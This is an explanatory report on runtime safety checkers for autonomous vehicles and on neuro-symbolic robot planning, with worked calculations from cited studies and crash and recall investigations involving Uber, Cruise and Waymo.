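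Developers usually have to use testing to set the threshold that triggers the monitor. Zheng and colleagues recommend testing close to known failures to find where normal behaviour becomes unsafe, but they stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee. Even if a proof covers the monitor's logic, the threshold may be based only on test results.

### When the driver and the checker miss the same object

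Suppose the learned driver misses one object in 1,000, and so does the checker. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. But if the checker misses 30 per cent of the objects that the driver misses, the joint rate is 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the independent rate. The checker then reduces the number of missed objects by a factor of about three rather than a thousand. Even if the checker misses only 1 per cent of the objects that the driver misses, the joint rate is ten times the independent rate.

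The driver and the checker can miss the same object for ordinary reasons. Low sun can blind both systems, and two networks trained on the same recordings will tend to miss the same kinds of object. A checker that takes its list of objects from the driver's perception system misses everything the driver misses, though it can still catch a bad plan around a detected object.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-authored, deal with this by giving the checker a detector of its own. It groups lidar points by their geometry and involves no trained network. Earlier work had derived a condition under which this detector is certain to find an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

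y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. To illustrate, suppose k is 0.01 and c is 0.2 metres. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.6 metres high at 40 metres, but one only 0.3 metres high at no more than 10 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only from about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). To guarantee that it won't hit such low objects, the car has to drive that slowly.

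The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

In a driving simulator, the team made a learned driver behave as if it had missed an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unchecked driver crashed in all ten runs, while the checker stopped the car in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane and the car could safely drive past, the unchecked driver finished all ten runs. With the original checker, the car finished only one, because the checker had no information about lanes and braked for the obstacle.

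To reduce these needless stops, the team let the checker use the learned driver's estimate of the lanes. The checker then only released the throttle when an obstacle was in the next lane. The car finished seven of ten runs, taking about 15 seconds per run, compared with 10.5 for the unchecked driver.

Safety standards normally forbid a checker from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that a checker may use one if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prove that the guarantee fails if the checker uses a processing stage that also feeds the detector, since one fault there can cause errors in both. They count lane detection as independent by this definition, but a single network in their driver estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare might corrupt both estimates at once.

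The team's formulas show how much riskier the new checker is than the original when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault by itself causes an unsafe outcome 20 per cent of the time, an unchecked missed obstacle does so 80 per cent of the time, and a lane fault misleads the new checker half the time. The chance of an unsafe outcome is then 84 per cent without a checker, 20 per cent with the original one and 52 per cent with the one that uses lanes. Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because the original guarantee never covered lane faults. They treat correct lanes as a precondition, like working brakes. That comparison is generous, since glare can cause lane faults but rarely makes brakes fail.

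The team also tested a gentler response, in which the checker passes the missed obstacle to the planner as a constraint and requests a new plan before braking. The car finished 29 of 39 runs this way. This test needed a different driving system because the end-to-end network had no input for such a constraint.

### Checks in commercial driving systems

Aurora builds its rules into the choice of a plan, as Bagnell explains in *AI Alignment* (2024). Many times a second, its software proposes many paths, all of which the truck can physically drive, ranks them and follows the best. The ranking is learned mainly from expert drivers. Each path gets a reward. The formula that produces a classifier's confidence scores then converts the rewards into the probability that an expert would choose each path. Training adjusts the rewards to make the paths that experts actually took as probable as possible.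 The hand-written invariants override this learned preference. For example, the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. Many of the rules cover events too rare for expert recordings to be much help, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on an interstate.

This makes it easy to trace a rejected path to a rule, but the rules and the learned ranking depend on the same perception of the road. Bagnell notes that a rule about leaving the roadway requires a meaningful internal notion of "roadway". If perception puts the road's edge in the wrong place, the system enforces the rule at the wrong edge. He also does not explain what the truck does if every proposed path breaks a rule, a case for which a Simplex system has a fallback.

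Torc, which develops software for Freightliner's driverless lorries and plans to launch it in 2027, runs hand-coded rules alongside its trained networks. The networks handle perception, prediction and planning, and the company trains them jointly using reinforcement learning. An arbitration step is meant to ensure that their output doesn't break the basic rules of driving. Torc calls the hand-coded part "inherently verifiable". That is true of single rules, but someone still has to verify how the rules interact and how the arbitration step chooses between two plans, and Torc describes neither in detail.

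Waymo comes closest to the Simplex pattern. A separate onboard layer checks every trajectory the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent but also "AI-based", and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which departs from Sha's original idea. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo summarises the paper's argument that reliability comes from a simple, reliable core, not from how different the two parts are. A learned checker may catch many errors, but verifying it poses the same problems as verifying any neural network.

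It is unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, an earlier account of the system, describes one large model that fuses the sensor data and produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, an object the model misses could be absent from both the plan and the check. Waymo may have other safeguards, but neither description gives enough detail to estimate how often the plan and the check would miss the same object.

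### The case for end-to-end driving

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which the companies describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. The case for such designs starts from a weakness of simple checkers, which will block some good plans because they understand less than the driver.

Suppose a parked van blocks a narrow street and the only way past it crosses a solid line. A network trained on human driving can learn to wait for a gap and go around. A checker with the rule "never cross a solid line" would keep the car behind the van. Its programmers can add an exception for blocked lanes, but the checker then has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting at a light. After enough exceptions, it needs nearly as much perception and judgement as the network it checks. Waymo's use of AI in its validation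 layer suggests that checkers face this problem in practice.

Advocates can also argue that training improves a network as a whole, whereas people must maintain guardrails by hand. Opponents concede part of this: Torc calls writing rule-based models intensive and time-consuming, and Urmson accepts that data-driven systems will outperform hand-engineered ones as computing becomes cheaper. A checker can also create problems. If it stops the car halfway through a merge, it leaves the network in a situation that may rarely appear in its training recordings.

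Critics answer that rare errors matter more in a car than in a chatbot. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation, but the interview contains no figures for the comparison. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes favour its head start, and that its experience doesn't settle the debate.

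Urmson predicts that developers of end-to-end systems will still have to add rules. People often roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them will too, unless someone adds code to make it stop. He expects these patches to pile up until nobody can maintain them. Urmson's company sells a competing approach, however, and developers could avoid such patches by removing rolling stops from the training data or penalising them during reinforcement learning. Still, the example shows that a network can imitate human driving well and break the law.

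The two approaches are also compatible. Bansal and colleagues added their checker to an end-to-end network without changing the network, and Waymo trains its model from end to end while keeping a validation layer. When a person supervises an end-to-end system, as with the version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described earlier, that person is the checker. It is harder to determine which decisions a separate component can evaluate better than the network. Checking that the car can stop before a solid object takes little understanding, so the objection about blocking good plans is weak there, but it is much stronger for traffic rules with many exceptions.

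### Wrong rules and unsafe stops

A checker can work as designed and still enforce the wrong limit. The monitor in the first example, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, depends on an assumed braking rate. If a wet road halves the real rate, the monitor intervenes too late and the car hits the obstacle.

The fallback may also be unsafe. The proof for the recoverable set requires the fallback to end in a state where the machine can safely remain. A car parked off the road meets this condition, but a car stopped in a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance does not.

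A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in its lane in 5 seconds and 75 metres. If it slows at 2 m/s² while moving to the hard shoulder, it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres. It must also find a gap in the next lane, predict whether the traffic there will let it in, and check that the shoulder is empty. Moving to the shoulder is the safer fallback, but it depends on the kind of perception and prediction that stopping in lane was meant to avoid.

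Monitors can also require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave the area while avoiding the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs far more to develop. On the road, a monitor for the obstacle ahead may require hard braking while a lorry is following too closely for the car to brake safely. A checker that compares the two dangers has to predict what the lorry's driver will do, and there may be no safe option.

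## Do robots do better when symbolic planning is combined with learned skills?

A robot can use a symbolic planner to choose each step and trained networks to carry it out, whereas a runtime monitor can only reject what a trained network proposes. This is one form of neuro-symbolic system, which combines trained networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. In published comparisons, such robots have done much better than purely learned ones on puzzles and household tasks with many steps. Most of these comparisons took place in simulation, on tasks that suit a planner.

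### Planning a three-block tower

Researchers often use the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to test robots on long tasks. Suppose blocks 1, 2 and 3, numbered from smallest to largest, form a tower in the leftmost of three areas. The robot must rebuild the tower in the rightmost area, moving one block at a time and never putting a larger block on a smaller one.

The planner describes the scene with true-or-false facts, called predicates, like those in the book-fetching example. At the start, these are true:

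on(1, 2), on(2, 3), on(3, left), clear(1), clear(middle), clear(right)

One action description covers every possible move:

- Action: move(x, from, to)
- Preconditions: on(x, from), clear(x), clear(to), fits(x, to)
- Effects: on(x, to) and clear(from) become true, while on(x, from) and clear(to) become false

Here fits(x, to) is true if the destination is an area or a larger block. Programmers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, a standard language for planners. The shortest plan has seven moves:

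1. Block 1 to the right
2. Block 2 to the middle
3. Block 1 onto block 2
4. Block 3 to the right
5. Block 1 to the left
6. Block 2 onto block 3
7. Block 1 onto block 2

Perception can fail before the robot moves. A trained network has to work out the starting predicates from camera images, and if it misses a cup, the plan is valid only for a scene without the cup.

Suppose the skill fails during the first move, and block 1 slips and lands in the middle. If the planner records the action's listed effects without checking them, its record will show block 1 on the right and the middle as clear. The robot will then put block 2 on top of block 1 in the second move, which breaks the rules. Checking where the blocks are after every move would prevent this, provided that perception is correct.

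The action description can also be wrong. If someone leaves out fits(x, to), the planner finds a five-move "solution" whose second move puts block 2 on block 1.

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If each move succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the robot can't recover from errors, it completes a seven-move plan about 70 per cent of the time. A four-block tower takes 15 moves, and the robot completes all of them only 46 per cent of the time.

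### Learning the rules from demonstrations

People traditionally write the predicates and actions by hand. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives them from demonstrations of single skills. A person labels each skill and marks which before-and-after pictures show the same arrangement of objects. This produces a graph in which points are arrangements and links are moves. A solver then searches for the simplest set of predicates and actions that generates the same graph. Nobody has to state the rule about size, because no link in the graph breaks it.

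The resulting description also makes the skills easier to learn. If a move involves only block 1 and the right-hand area, the software hides all other objects from the network and expresses positions relative to the gripper. The network then doesn't have to learn the same movement separately for every place on the table.

Lorang and colleagues compared this system with three imitation learners, two of which had a separate network for choosing the next step. None of the three ever solved the Hanoi puzzle, even with 500 complete demonstrations. The combined system solved it after seeing only single moves, and it failed only when a skill did not have its expected effect. On a forklift task that needed no planning, all the methods performed about equally well. The tests ran in a simulator that supplied the objects' positions, so they did not cover errors in camera-based perception.

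Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in *The Price Is Not Right*. Their combined system had to estimate block positions from two simulated cameras. They compared it with a stronger baseline, π0, a large pretrained vision-language-action model that they trained further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions. The combined system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing single blocks.

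On the three-block puzzle, the combined system succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the better of two π0 versions. On a four-block puzzle that was new to both, the combined system succeeded 78 per cent of the time and π0 never did. Training π0 also used nearly 100 times as much energy as training the combined system.

If moves fail independently, 95 per cent success over seven moves means 99.3 per cent per move, and 78 per cent over 15 moves means 98.4 per cent. The failure rate per move therefore roughly doubled with the fourth block. The planner could handle the longer puzzle without new training, but the physical skills became less reliable.

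One version of π0 received a correct plan from a planner, one instruction at a time, and the simulator checked that each step was complete before issuing the next instruction. This version still succeeded at most 34 per cent of the time. A correct plan was clearly not enough, so much of the combined system's lead must have come from skills that worked with object positions instead of whole images.

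### Household tasks

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested a combined system on household tasks such as putting food in a fridge or heating an object before putting it away. The system ran in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, where the agent sees the room through a camera.

A vision-language model first searches the room for the objects the task requires. If it proposes that an apple is in the fridge, the software records this only after views from several positions or a successful interaction support it. A language model then writes a plan. At each point, the software removes every continuation that can't lead to an action whose preconditions hold. For example, the plan has to open a closed fridge before it can take the apple out. A tree search compares alternative plans by estimating how far from the goal each one ends.

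With language models of 4 to 27 billion weights, the system succeeded on 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of 200 VirtualHome tasks and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent of 134 ALFWorld tasks. When the largest of these models chose each action directly from the camera image, it succeeded on 62.5 per cent of the VirtualHome tasks and 26.9 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial model from Google, achieved 91.0 and 50.8 per cent using the same direct method.

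Albinhassan and colleagues tested which part of the planning method mattered by giving the largest model the same description of each scene and varying how it planned. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| With preconditions enforced | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| With tree search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| With both | 99.0 | 95.5 |

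In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either enforcing preconditions or adding search was enough. In ALFWorld, some plans had 30 actions. Enforcing preconditions alone ensured that each action was possible but not that it was useful, and search alone wasted effort on plans that could not work.

### Smaller gains in ordinary manipulation

Symbolic structure has helped less on tasks that researchers did not choose for their long chains of decisions. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a small vision-language-action model. A fixed grammar splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into picking up, placing and closing. The model receives the current step along with the full instruction. The software moves to the next step only when a trained classifier labels the current one complete and the gripper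 meets a simple rule. For picking up, the gripper must have received a command to close and its fingers must still be apart, which suggests that something is between them.

With five demonstrations per task, this raised the success rate from 71.2 to 76.5 per cent on LIBERO and from 45.4 to 51.8 per cent on a sample of LIBERO-Plus. On a real arm, the combined system succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the original model in 40. Within LIBERO, the gain was largest on the long tasks, where success rose from 29.3 to 42.0 per cent, but results on these tasks varied greatly between training runs. Over three runs, the original model averaged 29.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, while the combined system averaged 45.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

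Explicitly tracking steps also accounted for little of that gain. In one test on the long tasks, success fell only from 40.6 to 38.0 per cent when Zhu and colleagues removed the tracker. It fell to 28.2 per cent when they instead left out a training stage in which the robot practised and learned from its own successes. But that stage depended partly on the symbolic structure, because the original model never succeeded in 640 practice attempts and so had no successes to learn from.

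*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for handling surgical instruments. A task graph records which steps depend on which others, including steps a person performs, and a memory records what has happened. The paper's 75 trials on a real robot tested only whether the robot could find the right object and destination, not the graph or the memory.

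With a coloured ring drawn on the camera image, the robot chose the correct container in all ten trials where the choice was ambiguous. Without the ring, it chose correctly in five, the result expected from guessing, because the instruction referred only to the "highlighted" container and nothing else identified it. A version trained to attend to the correct area without a ring, with "left" or "right" in the instruction, also succeeded in all ten trials. The trials show that the robot follows such cues, but don't yet show that a task graph improves its performance.

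### Were the comparisons fair?

The table compares the best combined system in each test with the best purely learned competitor. Figures are success rates in per cent.

| Study | Task | Combined | Learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues | Three-block Hanoi, simulated | 95 | 34 | Labelled moves between arrangements |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | VirtualHome | 99.5 | 91.0 | Action descriptions and formal goals |
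| Albinhassan and colleagues | ALFWorld | 97.8 | 50.8 | Action descriptions and formal goals |
| Zhu and colleagues | LIBERO, simulated | 76.5 | 71.2 | Grammar, seven basic actions, gripper rules |
| Zhu and colleagues | Real arm | 60 | 40 | Grammar, seven basic actions, gripper rules |

Hanoi suits a planner almost perfectly because the three-block puzzle has only 27 legal arrangements, nothing moves unless the robot moves it, and a few predicates describe everything that matters. Folding a towel would suit one far less, because a towel can take any number of shapes and no obvious set of predicates describes them. The small gain on LIBERO is therefore probably a better guide to everyday manipulation than the large gain on Hanoi.

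The combined systems also had information that their competitors lacked. Duggan and colleagues gave π0 six times as many demonstrations, but gave only the combined system the list of feasible moves between arrangements, which amounts to the rules of the puzzle. In the household tests, people described what each action requires and changes for the combined systems, while the direct models had to infer this from error messages. This doesn't invalidate the results, since planners are meant to use such knowledge. But part of the advantage comes from the people who wrote it down, and someone would have to do that again for a new kind of task.

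The household simulators leave out motor control. Opening a fridge, for example, is a single command, so a success rate of 99.5 per cent does not show whether a real gripper could grasp the handle.

Stronger learned competitors might have reduced the gaps. π0 is an older model that did badly on LIBERO-Plus when the camera moved. Duggan and colleagues also used its default training settings, which applied a conversion their data did not need. They report that removing it did not change the overall pattern. Zhu and colleagues limited every competitor to two billion weights and five demonstrations per task. Models trained on the full set of demonstrations do far better on LIBERO, so their study shows that structure helps when data are scarce, but it does not show that structure beats the best learned models.

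### From camera images to predicates

A planner's conclusions can be no better than its predicates, and each predicate has to be connected to the physical world. Suppose a robot treats on(1, 2) as true when the estimated centre of block 1 is within 2 centimetres horizontally of the centre of block 2 and at the right height above it. If the estimate is wrong by 3 centimetres, the robot may treat on(1, 2) as false even though the block is properly stacked. A looser limit accepts more correct stacks, but also a block that is about to fall off.

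In the Hanoi example, three facts of the form on(x, y) determine the whole arrangement. If a detector gets each fact right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 81 per cent chance (0.99²¹) of getting all three right before every one of seven moves. Checking several images helps only if the errors don't persist from one image to the next.

Most of the remaining failures in the household tests occurred because the system had a wrong or incomplete description of the scene. For example, it could overlook a fork that blended into the tabletop. Such errors caused about 2.3 per cent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks to fail. Only 1.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks failed after the system had obtained a usable description.

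Zhu and colleagues measured whether a robot has really completed a step when its software moves on to the next. With the gripper rule, the simulator confirmed 68.2 per cent of these transitions within a short time, compared with 23.2 per cent without it. The rule helps because it uses the gripper's own measurements, which don't depend on the images. However, it can establish only that the gripper is holding something, so it is still satisfied if the robot picks up a white bowl instead of the black one.

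Quartey trained networks to produce each movement together with its expected effect on the predicates, so that a planner can check progress against the plan. In a simulated task, the robot had to open a barrier and push blocks through. The joint network predicted the predicates with 93.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 per cent for a separate predictor, and completed the task more reliably. On two more realistic manipulation tasks, the results were mixed, and a network that produced only movements did better in some versions.

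In one demonstration, the experimenters closed the barrier while the robot was pushing a block. The predicted predicates changed, the planner made a new plan, and the robot reopened the barrier. But Quartey points out that these values are predictions, not independent measurements. The network predicts the result of a movement before the next image arrives, so if it wrongly predicts that a grasp will succeed, the planner may briefly treat the failed grasp as successful.

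### What a checked plan adds to assurance

Quartey describes a "capability–assurance gap" between what a robot can do and the evidence for confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. A robot that completes 95 per cent of its tasks is capable, but that figure doesn't show that it obeyed every constraint on a particular occasion. For example, it could have rebuilt the tower but broken a constraint by briefly putting block 3 on block 1.

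A symbolic plan closes part of this gap. Every move in the Hanoi model requires fits(x, to), so if the tower starts in a legal arrangement, no plan can put a larger block on a smaller one. An engineer can establish this without running the robot, and software can check a new plan before the arm moves. Every plan the household system produces is similarly guaranteed to satisfy the preconditions of each action. When something goes wrong, engineers can compare the recorded predicates with the camera images to find out whether the description or the plan was at fault.

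The guarantee covers only the model, and Albinhassan and colleagues state that it transfers to the actual environment only if the action descriptions are sound and the system has identified the right objects. Engineers can check those conditions only by testing, for example by measuring how often the detector and each skill fail. Combining symbolic planning with learned skills therefore lets engineers test these questions separately, but it doesn't replace the tests with a proof.

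DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme is based on the belief that such combinations are the key to trustworthy autonomy. CSIAC, an information centre of the US defence department, reports that DARPA selected teams to explore various hybrid designs. Its account describes the programme's aims but gives no test results, so it isn't evidence that the approach works. The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, informally defines trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". This is a demanding aim for symbolic methods, because a planner can be checked only against requirements that someone has specified.

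### More data or more engineering?

Roboticists disagree about whether robots mainly need more training data or more engineered structure. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, so that they can collect data as they work. Advocates of more training data reply that large models overtook hand-built systems in language and vision, and that hand-chosen predicates limit what a robot can represent.

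Training on more data has brought real progress. Extra demonstrations largely fixed one robot model's trouble with a moved camera on LIBERO-Plus. Without a planner, Gemini-3-Flash completed 91.0 per cent of the VirtualHome tasks, close to the smallest combined system's 94.5 per cent. It had apparently learned, from general training on images and text, much of the household knowledge that people wrote into the planner by hand.

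Advocates of structure can point to tasks whose steps combine in many ways. Four-block Hanoi has 81 legal arrangements, which give 6,480 pairs of different starts and goals. One action description covers them all, whereas an imitation learner must either see enough of them or work out the rule. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long advocated hybrids, welcomed the Hanoi comparison as support for his view. He argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models recognise patterns well but plan inefficiently, and that a hybrid should use a different tool for each. The result fits that argument, but π0 performed poorly even with a correct plan, so poor planning wasn't its only problem.

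The most impressive recent Hanoi result comes from *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system solved the puzzle on a physical robot with a 100 per cent success rate, having learned only from recordings of short, undirected play. Large pretrained models succeeded only when their training data contained the solution. The system is hard to classify as either symbolic or learned, because it searches for a plan as a symbolic planner does but without hand-written predicates.

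The software picks a limited set of reference states from the recordings. For each candidate, it estimates how many steps a learned controller would need to reach it from other recorded states. It then keeps adding the candidate that the controller should be able to reach from the most uncovered states within a fixed number of steps, until every state is covered. A second network learns which reference states can follow which, and an ordinary search finds the shortest route to the goal. The controller uses the robot's cameras to move from each state to the next. The controller can therefore probably carry out each step of the plan, which a hand-written action description does not ensure.

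The drawback is that the plan is harder to check. Each reference state comes from a recorded image, so an engineer could look at the images along the route. But the system contains no written rule against putting a larger disc on a smaller one, so the engineer would have to judge from the images whether the plan ever does this.

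## What do crashes and recalls show about which part fails?

Crash investigations and recalls record what went wrong on public roads, whereas benchmarks test failures that researchers have anticipated. Some of these records are detailed enough to trace an error from perception through to control. If trained networks were the fragile part and explicit rules the dependable part, most of these errors should begin in perception.

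Two US agencies produce most of the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and determines their probable cause, but it can't order a recall. NHTSA investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. When a company recalls vehicles, it describes the defect to NHTSA in its own words.

In a perception failure, the vehicle has a wrong or incomplete description of the scene. In a rule or priority failure, the description is good enough, but the vehicle chooses the wrong action because of a preference that people wrote or training produced. In an interface failure, one part loses or misuses information that another part had. People can also fail by giving a wrong instruction or not taking over, and a fallback can cause harm. One crash may involve several of these failures.

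### Uber: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The most complete account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s). Gentle braking at 1.8 m/s² from that point would have stopped it in time.

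In the seconds before the fatal Uber crash, the self-driving software switched between labelling the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It could label something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

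The label affected how the software predicted her path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions for prediction, which discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, which is easy to measure from a series of positions but impossible from one.

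Uber's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's developers had programmed this delay to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in this crash, it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have avoided the impact, but it would have reduced the speed to roughly 15 mph.

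Autoware's obstacle module has a similar condition, but a separate function handles emergencies. Uber's car also had such a function, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

The unstable labels were a perception failure. The other faults were explicit design choices: the crosswalk restriction, the discarded positions, the delay and the condition on hard braking. An engineer could have found all of them by reading the design before the crash, but inspectable rules help only if someone checks them with the right situation in mind.

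The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking at a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but by then its engineers knew which case the software had to handle.

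### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other car. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

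Exponent judged that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The failure the case is known for came after the taxi had stopped. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view. Her lower legs were visible in a side camera, but according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. It also wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact.

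The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than stop where it was. The software also had the taxi's position wrong and did not detect that it was already in the kerbside lane. The taxi moved off at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Leaving the traffic lane is often a safer fallback than stopping in it, provided that the space around and under the vehicle is clear. The taxi's software had evidence that the space might not be clear, because it had been tracking a person directly ahead and the track ended just as the taxi hit something. A rule against moving when a tracked person disappears at the moment of a collision would have kept the taxi still, even though the software misclassified the impact. Programmers can't list every such exception in advance, even if this one is easy to write after the crash.

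The public account depends heavily on two reports that Cruise paid for. According to Cruise's summary of the order, California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise then commissioned a 109-page report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an 86-page technical report from Exponent. Koopman (2024) based his analysis on both and notes that the Exponent report is redacted. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients include General Motors and that the firm's report does not describe General Motors' internal discussions. Still, Exponent's main findings are damaging to Cruise, so they are less likely to be biased in its favour.

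### Waymo and school buses: the car that moved out of the way

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems and gave an unusually specific explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to treat itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove on to clear the road. The car had recognised the bus and was stopping or had stopped, so a failure to detect the bus doesn't explain the violation.

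A simple calculation shows how this can happen, although Waymo has not published how its software makes the choice. Suppose the software picks the option with the lower penalty. Waiting has a penalty of 10 times the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, and driving past has a penalty of 4. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty for waiting is 2, so the car stays. If a new predictor raises the estimate to 0.6, the penalty for waiting rises to 6 and the car goes. The car no longer obeys the rule about school buses, even though nobody has changed it. Waymo says its remedy stops the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over staying stopped for the bus. In this example, the remedy would rule out driving past at any probability.

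As with Caltech's vehicle Alice, the problem came from combining parts that each made sense separately. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, found the cause in October and finished updating its cars on 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the behaviour. Waymo reported no collisions.

The violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January, and Atlanta's schools had documented nine. At least one of the later incidents had a different cause.

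### When the remote helper was wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

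Stopping was the right decision, and asking for help replaced it with a wrong one. The agent made the immediate error, but the design allowed one mistaken word to release the car. Suppose the car's own sensors give a 90 per cent probability that the signals are active. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2 per cent of active buses and correctly answer "No" for 99 per cent of inactive ones. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

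0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.15

A 15 per cent chance of driving past children who are boarding is far too high, so software that combined the two sources would keep the car waiting or repeat the query. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include what the agent could see, the confidence level of the car's own software, or whether that software checked the answer against its cameras.

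On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had counted happened after the recall update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public document.

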